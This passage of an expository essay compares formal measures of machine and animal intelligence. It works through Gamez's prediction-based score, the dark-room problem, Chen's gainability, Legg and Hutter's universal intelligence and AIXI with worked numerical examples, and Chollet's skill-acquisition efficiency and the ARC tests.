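Gamez also corrects for similarity between environments, because an agent could otherwise double its score by taking the test in two nearly identical rooms. The correction multiplies the agent's total score by the complexity of all the environments described together, divided by the sum of their separate complexities. If two rooms each take 1,000 bits to describe, and both together take 1,050, the factor is 1,050/2,000, or 0.525. An agent that scored 300 in each room then gets 315 instead of 600. If the rooms had little in common and took 1,950 bits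 together, it would get 585.

Gamez calls the result crystallized intelligence, a psychologists' term for stored knowledge and skills. Psychologists use the term fluid intelligence for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but Gamez defines it as the rate at which the crystallized score changes. Oddly, under this definition, an agent that learned everything about a maze in one minute would have a fluid intelligence of zero after that, because its score would have stopped rising.

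### The maze experiment

Gamez tested the measure on a simulated agent in mazes made of walls, empty squares and squares with rewards. Three sensors detected what was in front of the agent and on either side, and a fourth detected what was in its own square. The agent could turn left or right or try to jump forward, but jumps into walls failed. It used its past experience to predict what its sensors would read after each move. Where it had no experience, it gave every possible reading the same probability.

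Before the test, the software switched off learning and made the agent try every possible movement in every location, which gave Gamez the actual probabilities. It then switched learning back on and compared the agent's predictions with these probabilities as the agent explored. To calculate fluid intelligence, Gamez fitted a smooth curve to the crystallized score over a window of time and took the curve's slope at the centre of the window. The agent gained nothing from the rewards in the maze, which were just another thing to predict.

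The experiment showed that a computer can calculate both scores in real time for a small system. Testing whether the scores measure intelligence would require comparing the scores of many different agents with independent evidence of their abilities. For people, there is some indirect evidence. Gamez later noted that many intelligence tests involve finding the next item in a sequence. Chen discusses this argument and cites a 2025 study by Dawson as showing that predictive ability correlates strongly with IQ. But completing a row of shapes on paper differs considerably from predicting one's own sensations.

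The method also depends on knowing the true probabilities, which is easy in a small maze and hard almost everywhere else. An examiner scoring weather forecasts, for example, can see whether it rained on a given day but not how likely rain was. If the examiner used this formula to compare forecasts with single outcomes, it would reward exaggerated confidence. A forecaster who believed that the chance of rain was 70 percent would expect to average 0.52 points by reporting that belief and 0.70 by claiming that rain was certain. The log score doesn't have this fault. To estimate the true probabilities, the examiner could group similar days and count how often it rained, but would then have to decide which days were similar.

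### The limits Gamez concedes

An agent that guesses at random still earns points, as the match of 0.35 for complete ignorance shows. Gamez suggests subtracting the score of a random guesser, but he is uneasy that an agent that did worse than chance would then have negative intelligence. The measure needs some correction of this kind to have a ratio scale, because twice the score can mean twice the intelligence only if total ignorance scores zero.

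An agent could also earn points for predictions that have nothing to do with its environment. A program might keep thousands of counters that each go up by one at every step, and predict all of them perfectly. Compression would make each counter worth little, but the program would still collect these points in every environment. Gamez proposes giving more weight to internal states that are statistically connected to the environment.

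He also concedes that nobody can test a system in every possible environment, so any score depends on the environments the examiner chose. Even in one complex environment, the examiner would have to estimate the score from a sample of that environment's states.

The most serious difficulty in scoring animals is deciding where their predictions are. A brain contains neurons, groups of neurons, electromagnetic waves and blood, and the examiner has to decide which of these to treat as predictions, which to treat as the states those predictions refer to, and which to ignore. Computers pose a similar problem, since an examiner could look at a program's variables or at the electrical activity of the memory chips. For small systems, Gamez suggests trying different choices and looking for the one with the highest score. For larger ones, he would often settle for an estimate based on a reasonable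 choice, so two careful examiners could give the same animal different scores.

A newer version of the measure has the same difficulty. In 2025 Gamez reported two experiments, one with an agent in a virtual maze and one with an agent that made predictions about time-series data (measurements taken at successive moments). Both agents are programs, so an examiner can look up their predictions. Comparing them with a real dog would first require a way to read the dog's predictions.

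Neuroscientists can do something like this with rats. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, describe experiments in which a rat chooses between the two arms of a Y-shaped maze. At first it explores both arms. Later it pauses at the fork, and cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, become active as if it were already running. Recordings of these cells suggest which route the rat is considering, but they usually require invasive surgery. Gamez's formula would also need the probabilities the rat assigns to what it will find on that route.

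### Accuracy that an animal can use

Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens defend a related view of intelligence as accurate prediction, but focus more on what the accuracy is for. Tjøstheim and Stephens had earlier described general intelligence as the ability to pick out patterns, ignore the details of one context and transfer accurate predictions to another, along with the ability to transform and compare things mentally. In 2025, they and Poth argued that such predictions matter because they let an organism control its situation when its surroundings are uncertain and its information is limited.

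They divide accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close predictions come to the right value on average, and precision is how narrow they are. A fox that expects to find mice somewhere in a field this week makes a true but imprecise prediction. If it expects a mouse at one burrow at dusk, its prediction is precise, but wrong if the mouse comes out at dawn.

How accurately an animal needs to predict depends on how much a wrong prediction would harm it. Poth and colleagues give the example of a tick that waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off, and then lets go. If it misses the animal, it has to use a lot of energy climbing back up, so it benefits from more accurate predictions. But an animal that spends too long refining a prediction may lose its meal to a competitor, so the most accurate predictor may not be the best forager.

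Poth and colleagues object that Gamez's measure leaves out such pressures, which differ between living things and machines. They are right about his formula, which counts an error about the colour of a leaf as heavily as an equally large error about the position of a hawk. To correct this, the examiner would have to weight the predictions by their importance to the animal, which requires knowing what the animal is trying to do. Poth and colleagues explain why accuracy is valuable but offer no formula for scoring it.

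Poth and colleagues also doubt that language models fit their account of intelligence. In their view, these models are good at general patterns but lose the details that make a prediction accurate in a particular case. Northwestern crows, by contrast, hide food beside rocks, in clumps of grass and on river banks, which Poth and colleagues interpret as one general idea, hiding food from view, adapted to the details of each place. A ballet dancer learning salsa can likewise draw on an existing sense of balance and timing. A language model trained on many texts about dancing could describe the steps, but it has no physical experience of dancing with a partner.

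Part of Poth and colleagues' criticism is that AI systems respond to an input and are then inert, whereas an animal constantly adjusts to its surroundings. This describes a language model on its own reasonably well but, like Sutton's similar criticism, is less convincing for a model that runs commands and reads the results. Poth and colleagues do consider models that control robots, but say that these still process information in a static way. They are right that energy use doesn't limit a trained network's errors the way hunger limits a crow's. Researchers would have to test whether this makes the network worse at handling new situations, since the examples of the crows and the dancer can't show whether it does.

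### The dark-room problem

Poth and colleagues draw on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle extends a similar idea to all living things. On these theories, an animal that feels colder than it predicted can reduce the mismatch by revising its prediction or by going somewhere warmer. Gamez, who is sympathetic to predictive theories of the brain, admitted in 2021 that there was little evidence for them.

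If animals only tried to minimise surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. This is the dark-room problem. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who takes the limited appeal of such a life as evidence that perception and action have purposes besides reducing surprise.

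The usual reply is that surprise depends on what a particular organism expects. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, these expectations include beliefs that natural selection built in, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar. Most animals would therefore be very surprised to be shut in a dark room for long. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find this surprising.

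Suppose a squirrel's inherited expectations assign a probability of 0.99 to being well fed in any given hour. In the dark room, once its food runs out, every hungry hour brings 6.64 bits of surprise. In the woods, strange noises and passing hawks might bring 2 bits an hour, but the squirrel can eat, so it leaves the room because it is less surprised outside.

But an ordinary forecaster would learn from a week without food. It would raise the probability of hunger to 0.99, and each hungry hour would then bring only 0.014 bits of surprise, so the squirrel would predict accurately while starving. The reply works only if the squirrel keeps expecting food despite the evidence, and so acts to get food instead of revising its prediction. Most people would call such an expectation a goal.

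Defenders of the theory come close to saying so themselves. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* calls these built-in expectations "prior preferences". It finds that an agent minimises free energy by fitting its model to its surroundings and, if it has prior preferences, also by acting to bring about the sensations it prefers. Poth and colleagues similarly say that an observer can interpret a temperature controller's desired temperature as a prediction.

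Describing beliefs and desires in the same mathematical terms may be an advantage for a theory of behaviour, but it causes problems for a measure of intelligence. A hungry squirrel that "predicts" a full stomach is making a large error, yet this error makes it leave the room. To avoid penalising the squirrel, an examiner would have to separate its forecasts from its wants, which requires knowing its goals.

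The dark room is less of a problem for Gamez, because his measure doesn't assume that agents act to reduce surprise. He also tries to expose the agent to every state it can distinguish, so it can't get a high score by staying in the dark. And 1,000 perfect predictions of darkness that compressed to a hundredth of their length would score only 10, compared with 90 for the agent in the corridor.

### Predictions that pay off

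Chen's extended predictive hypothesis defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. Chen includes the second ability because, by a definition based on prediction alone, two people who both predict rain would be equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting situations would be.

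Chen also divides prediction into two kinds. Reactive prediction is a fast response to an event, such as jumping out of the way of a truck. Spontaneous prediction needs no outside trigger and includes planning and forming hypotheses.

To illustrate gainability, Chen describes two people who both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses while they are cheap and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. Their forecasts are equally accurate, but Chen counts the second person as more intelligent because they benefited more. One might object, as Gamez did with the rock, that the second may simply have had more money to invest. Chen's proposed test could address this objection by putting people and machines in a simulated world, where the examiner can give them the same information and physical abilities.

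One version of the test involves doing the laundry. The examiner sets the amount of washing, the actual weather and the accuracy of the forecast. The person or robot says when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, which gives a score for prediction. The wetness of the clothes at the end gives a score for gainability. An examiner who wanted a single number for intelligence would still have to decide how much weight to give each score.

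The definition also has internal problems. Chen says someone who thinks of many possible actions could count as highly intelligent even if their predictions were inaccurate, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate prediction. Chen also concludes that the AI agents now common in business aren't intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. But a robot that could handle washing could take the laundry test and get a score on both parts.

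Benefit also depends on who is judging. In Chen's example, an animal licking a wound looks intelligent to an observer who thinks licking helps the wound heal, and foolish to one who thinks it causes infection. Chen accepts this subjectivity, arguing that the everyday idea of intelligence already depends on beliefs and desires. That may be right, but accepting it gives up one of the main attractions of the prediction criterion, that the examiner doesn't need to know what anyone wants.

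Some neuroscientists have long held that the brain evolved to predict the future. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further and treats prediction as fundamental to life as well as to the brain and intelligence. Even if he is right, an examiner still has to decide whether to count a prediction that doesn't affect what anyone does.

If predictions have to bring a benefit, as Chen proposes, the value of a forecast depends on what someone would have done without it. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days, and a person loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet. Without a forecast, they should carry the umbrella every day and lose 1 point a day. With a perfect forecast, they would carry it only on rainy days and lose an average of 0.3 points a day, so the forecast saves them 0.7. But someone who loses only half a point by getting wet should never carry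 an umbrella, and gains nothing from the same forecast. An examiner who wanted to score predictions by their effects would first have to find out how much each person minds getting wet.

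## Universal intelligence as reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter proposed their measure of universal intelligence in 2007 as an exact version of their verbal summary of other researchers' definitions. An agent's universal intelligence is the total reward it can expect in an environment, added up over all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting more. The environment defines a numerical reward for every outcome, so the examiner doesn't need to find out how much the agent cares about each one.

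### Scoring an agent in one environment

The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment goes first. The theory describes an agent only by the probability of each action after each possible history of observations, rewards and actions, so the agent could be a program, a table of rules or a person pressing keys.

Adding up rewards to compare agents is difficult because the ranking can depend on when the examiner stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points every turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent has 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the first has 900 and the second has 936.

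The usual solution is discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by a fixed fraction for each turn the agent must wait for it. If the fraction is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 when it is ten turns away and 0.004 when it is 100 turns away. The agent then has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this solution because any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

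Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Such an environment might give a reward of 0.01 a turn for 100 turns and then nothing, or 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on forever, or nothing for a million turns and then 1. The limit keeps the total finite and prevents an environment with rewards in the millions from outweighing all the others.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, even those with random events whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They argue that this class is wide enough because a computer could simulate every law of standard physics in this sense. But the class has infinitely many members, so they can't all have the same weight, because any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity.

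The weights therefore depend on simplicity. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight, so an environment with a Kolmogorov complexity of K bits has a weight of 2^−K. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and the sum runs over all the environments. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) lies between 0 and 1.

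The measure favours simple environments because of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that makes people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter consider this preference part of intelligence, and want a test that rewards it on average. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. This kind of luck adds little to a player's score, because a game with a special rule for round 13 usually needs a longer program than the same game without it, and so has less weight in the measure.

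Suppose there were only two environments, X with a complexity of 3 bits and Y with 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A earns 0.5 in X and 0.9 in Y, and agent B earns 0.6 in X and 0.1 in Y.

| Agent | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X has 3 bits and Y has 10 | Score if X has 10 bits and Y has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0634 | 0.1130 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0751 | 0.0131 |

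With the original complexities, A scores 0.5/8 + 0.9/1,024 = 0.0634 and B scores 0.6/8 + 0.1/1,024 = 0.0751. B scores higher even though A gets nine times as much reward in Y, because X counts 128 times as much as Y.

The last column swaps the two complexities, as a different reference machine could. Agent A then scores much higher, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. Seven bits would be a small difference between two programming languages, but each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so seven bits change it by a factor of 128.

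### Ranking simple agents

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, but Legg and Hutter rank a few simple agents by argument. An agent that acts at random comes last, apart from agents that try to do badly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also ranks low. It would earn a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment is fairly complex and so has a small weight. Deep Blue can't exploit even the simplest pattern in any other environment.

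A very basic learning program ranks above Deep Blue. The program keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation, takes the best action 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. A program that also remembers the previous turn ranks higher still. For example, it can learn to alternate between "up" and "down" in an environment that rewards only a change of action. The basic program can't learn this because it never relates one action to the last.

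The next program plans two turns ahead, which helps in an environment modeled on a playground slide. In turn k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^−(k+4), climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 2^−k. An agent that always rests gets 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16 in total. One that alternates between climbing and sliding gets 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. A program that plans only one turn ahead will rest, except when it happens to climb at random, while one that plans two turns ahead will climb.

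These rankings agree with common sense, but they rest on arguments about most environments, and Legg and Hutter say that more complex agents are usually hard to compare this way. They don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### AIXI and the role of prediction

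The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict what has happened so far. It weights the remaining programs by length, giving shorter ones more weight. It then works out what each program predicts for every possible course of action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

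Suppose AIXI has one move left and only two programs still fit its history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. (In reality there would be infinitely many.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Going left yields a reward of 0.5 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, while going right yields 0.2 under the shorter and 0.9 under the longer. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for left and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34 for right, so AIXI goes left. If an earlier observation had ruled out the shorter program, AIXI would go right.

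Prediction is therefore essential to AIXI, but only as a means to reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it never tries. This ignorance might lower AIXI's score under the prediction criterion, but under universal intelligence it does so only if it leads to a lower reward.

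AIXI would need infinite computation, so nobody can build it. An agent can outperform it in a particular environment by starting with more knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that Google's self-driving car system would drive better than AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads, but that the car system would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving.

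The idea still influences AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, places universal AI at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence and describes it as theoretically well understood. The mathematics is well understood, but the order of agents along the continuum depends on the choice of reference machine.

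### A test that a computer can run

The most obvious objection is that Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so neither is the measure. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can fully check for that, so they test sequences for many particular regularities. If they had defined randomness as passing those tests, a sequence built with a hidden pattern could have passed them all and counted as random.

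This is a good reason to keep the definition if someone can approximate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The software generates random environment programs, runs an agent in each and averages the rewards. Each additional bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so simple environments count for more without anyone having to calculate their complexity.

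Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces a random symbol. Each environment is a program that reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. The software discards any program that takes more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn. It also runs each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

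In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness expected. The random agent ranked lowest, and an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action ranked second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the long-run value of actions, ranked above them, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, ranked highest. MC-AIXI scored higher when it planned more and when it had a longer memory, though the benefit of memory seemed to level off.

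This is encouraging, though all the agents were small learning programs whose ranking the researchers could guess in advance. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its advantage in shorter trials. The original measure avoids choosing a time limit because each environment determines when rewards arrive, but AIQ adds up undiscounted rewards over a trial whose length the examiner chooses. AIQ's ranking of MC-AIXI therefore depends on the kind of choice that Legg and Hutter had tried to eliminate.

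Legg and Veness also discuss experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same small environments. The people did no better. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They may be right, but AIQ could favour algorithms for a similar reason, since short random programs generate its environments, and they didn't test people on it.

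*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. An examiner can calculate this score but has to choose the tasks and weights. Universal intelligence was attractive largely because it avoided this choice.

### The choice of reference machine

An agent's score also depends on the choice of reference machine, and better computers wouldn't change that. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable choice of machine can give almost any agent a very high or very low score. In one environment they describe, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. They discount and rescale rewards so that heaven is worth 1 in total. An examiner can choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Then, whatever else an agent can do, it scores above 0.999 if it starts with the right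 action and below 0.001 if it starts with the wrong one.

The examiner could look up AIXI's first action and make that action lead to hell. AIXI would then score close to zero, unless its designer rebuilt it to use the new machine. The examiner could also choose a machine on which an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible score.

AIXI's own reference machine can cause similar trouble even if the examiner's machine is reasonable. Leike and Hutter built a "dogmatic" version of AIXI that strongly believes from the start that departing from certain rules leads to hell. While it follows the rules, it sees no evidence against this belief, so it never tests the belief unless it expects almost no reward from obeying. If the rules let it predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, it would be right a third of the time, while an agent that guessed at random would be right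 half the time. Adding a separate instruction to explore can help, but exploring may involve actions that the agent expects to greatly reduce its reward.

Legg and Hutter had recognised in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter call AIXI a "relative theory" because its optimality depends on the machine. They also say that researchers should consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but excluding such machines requires a definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by starting from how easily different machines can imitate one another, but the average he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can translate into a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

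*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that if some class of machines is especially good for learning from data, that class can't allow arbitrary weights. This rules out some classes but doesn't identify the right one.

We also can't avoid the weights by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, because no agent outranks another by that standard. Leike and Hutter show that if two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads them to that situation and then rewards the first agent forever and the second never. Even the two-turn planner beats the random agent only on average, and the average depends on the weights.

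Practical tests may be less sensitive to the choice of language than the proofs imply. Legg and Veness got broadly the same results when they changed the number of symbols in their BF machine from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and when they reversed the order in which it wrote the reward and the observation. But these were all small changes to one language, and they describe their experiment as a single data point. Running the same agents on several unrelated languages would be a better check.

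The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, reduces the problem by using only letter sequences in which one rule is much simpler than all the others. A modest change of machine is then unlikely to change which letter should come next, which is what test-takers have to work out. The difficulty of a sequence is graded by the length and running time of the program that generates it. The sequence a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9, and the answer is m. The test excludes a, b, b, c, c because two rules of similar length give different answers. If each letter appears one more time than the last, the next letter is c, but if every letter after the first appears twice, it is d.

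Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine. On a bare computer, a program that produces the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" would be long because it would have to contain the map or the list. A language model needs only a phrase such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of a question is the number of bits the model needs to encode the best such phrase, given the start of the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model takes to work out the answer.

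Twelve language models took this test. They answered questions correctly less often the harder the questions were by this measure (correlation −0.79), and their overall scores correlated at 0.76 with an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. This is better evidence than a ranking of five or six toy programs. But the new test still depends on its reference machine, which now builds in the human culture that the language model learned from. That may well be an improvement for testing systems that people will use, but it gives up the aim of a measure free of any human point of view. The test also involves no actions, so an agent never has to explore. Legg and Veness considered the original C-test incomplete for this reason.

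Some critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but objects to using Occam's razor to justify the weights. Some preference is hard to avoid, however, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all methods do equally well on average when all possible problems have equal weight. Legg and Hutter reply that these theorems don't apply to their measure, because its weights are unequal. They are correct, but this means that the differences between agents' scores come partly from the weights, so a critic can fairly ask why these weights are the right ones.

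### Where the goal comes from

In Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence, reward comes from outside the agent. They concede that people do not work this way, since the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. But if an agent controlled its own reward, its best strategy would be to always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate theory would have a separate goal system that observes the world and issues rewards, but they include this system in the environment to keep the theory simple.

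*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI by replacing the reward signal with a mathematical function that defines the agent's goals in terms of its history of actions and observations. This allows a much wider range of goals, but someone still has to supply the function.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises a broader objection in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (Goertzel, 2012). He doubts that the concepts of prediction and reward will describe minds far beyond the human level. Such minds might not experience time as a linear flow, in which case prediction might matter less to them. The pursuit of reward might also be a feature of early minds that live with material scarcity. Goertzel accepts that prediction and reward are closely related to intelligence in people and animals, and had himself proposed a more realistic version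 of Legg and Hutter's definition.

Goertzel admits that these ideas are speculative, and they are difficult to use as an objection because they include no alternative measure. He quotes a more concrete argument from Matt Mahoney, who wrote the neural-network compression program. Mahoney says that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, but that none, except perhaps evolution, behaves like an agent that learns from rewards. He also doubts that their intelligence has anything to do with prediction.

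A defender of the measure could reply that knowledge and computing power are not enough for intelligence, or a large library with a fast computer would qualify. Legg and Hutter say that if an agent never pursues a goal, its intelligence can't be observed and has no practical consequences. This is a reason not to call the internet intelligent, since it has no obvious goal of its own. The argument is less convincing for humanity, which has eradicated smallpox and landed people on the Moon without any single reward signal. To test humanity with their formula, an examiner would have to invent a reward and persuade eight billion people to pursue it.

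Goertzel's version of the definition also counts how efficiently a system uses its resources, which Legg and Hutter exclude. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They accept that even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. François Chollet's measure, skill-acquisition efficiency, by contrast gives less credit for skill that comes from built-in knowledge or long practice.

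### Why distant goals earn no extra credit

The limit on total reward also determines how long-term goals count toward an agent's score. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 0.5 on the next turn in one environment and a million turns later in another. If the two environments are equally complex, success in either adds the same amount to the score. The second will often count for less, though, because its program has to specify the delay. If that takes ten extra bits, the second environment has 1/1,024 of the first one's weight.

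The measure counts success at distant goals but gives no extra credit for their distance. An agent that plans only 20 turns ahead will do badly wherever it has to give up small rewards now for a larger one much later, while AIXI plans as far ahead as each environment requires. Suppose two environments are equally complex, but one gives its reward at once and the other only after years of steady work with many interruptions. An agent that gets 0.6 in the first and nothing in the second scores higher than one that gets nothing in the first and 0.5 in the second. The long-term goal criterion would rank the second agent higher.

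## Learning new tasks and the ARC tests

Universal intelligence scores an agent on its rewards, regardless of how it acquired the skill that earned them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to measuring skill alone. He argued that developers can give a system any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. Such skill shows little about how the system would handle a task that neither it nor its developers had seen before.

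### Bought skill and chess

To show how far training data can go, Chollet describes a program that only stores situations, each with a good response, and looks up the one most similar to the present situation. With enough entries, it could play any video game well. Adding more entries would raise its score but would not make it any better at handling situations unlike those it has stored.

He thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this table, and gave OpenAI Five as an example. This program beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play, about 39,000 times as much practice as a person gets in 10,000 hours. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

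Researchers had already learned a similar lesson from chess. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed abilities that people use in chess, such as planning, memory and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a machine would need them too. But Deep Blue used a very different method to beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chollet thinks its builders learned how to make a chess program but little about human thought.

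Chess skill is still good evidence of intelligence in a person, because a strong player must have learned the game with a general ability that they could have used to learn many other things. If a program's skill comes from its engineers, the general ability was theirs. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer did something clever, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that this complaint confuses intelligence, the process that produces skills, with its products. The critics were looking for that process, and each new program was only one of its products.

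His argument limits what we can infer from skill, but it doesn't show that a skilled program lacks intelligence. Even on his view, a program that started with only the rules of chess and became good after a few dozen games would be impressive. An examiner has to know how the program learned, which can't be determined from its playing strength.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains over a scope of tasks for the prior knowledge and experience it is given. The scope is the set of tasks the examiner cares about. Priors are what the system knew about a task before it started learning. Experience is the useful information it received while learning, counting only what it didn't already know. The definition also accounts for generalisation difficulty, which is how much of the task the system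 still has to work out for itself.

Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are all fractions of the Kolmogorov complexity of the solution, the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks T of [ w(T) × θ(T) × Σ p(C) × GD(T, C) / (P(T) + E(T, C)) ]

where w(T) is the weight of the task and θ(T) is the skill the system reaches. The sum runs over the courses of training C that bring the system to this skill, each with a probability p(C). GD is the generalisation difficulty, P the priors and E the experience.

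Suppose two learners take up a card game, and the shortest program that plays it well has 1,000 bits. Both already know 100 of these bits, so P is 0.1. The lessons contain another 400, and the learners have to work out the remaining 500, so GD is 0.5. Both end up playing 90 percent of hands correctly. The quick learner needs to go through the lessons only once, so E is 0.4. The slow learner needs to go through them six times, so E is 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. If the game has a weight of 1, the quick learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9. The slow learner plays equally well but scores a fifth as much, 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 2.4) = 0.18.

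A program whose designer had built in the whole strategy would play just as well but score zero, because it would have nothing left to work out. Chollet takes the same view of Deep Blue.

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real task such as driving a car, because nobody knows the shortest program that can do it. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. A good test should use tasks that are new to the system and its developers, require little prior knowledge and allow little practice.

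The score also depends on when the examiner starts counting experience. A physicist may learn engineering quickly because she already knows mechanics. If the examiner starts with her first engineering lesson, her physics counts as a prior and lowers her score. If the examiner starts at her birth, her physics lessons count as experience. The same choice arises on a much larger scale with a language model, which has trained on a vast amount of text before anyone tests it.

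Someone also has to choose the scope of the test. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this by including every computable environment, but Chollet thinks human tasks are the right reference. He points out that human minds are specialised. For example, people can find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when the aim is the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule based on choosing the farthest point. Human tasks suit researchers who want machines with human abilities, but they are less suitable for testing animals. Chollet notes that people don't perceive an octopus's camouflage as intelligent, although it is complex and adaptable, and a test made of human tasks would miss it too.

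### From coloured grids to games without instructions

The 2019 paper also introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grids show green outlines, some with gaps, on a black background. The rule is to turn every black area that green completely encloses yellow.

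This puzzle requires some knowledge, such as the difference between inside and outside. Chollet tried to limit such knowledge to roughly what people have from birth, so that vocabulary and schooling would give no advantage. Each puzzle has a new rule and only a few examples, which gives little chance to practice.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet runs with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now calls the original test ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules more complex. A puzzle might combine several rules or make one depend on context. For example, shapes with a blue border might move right while all others move left.

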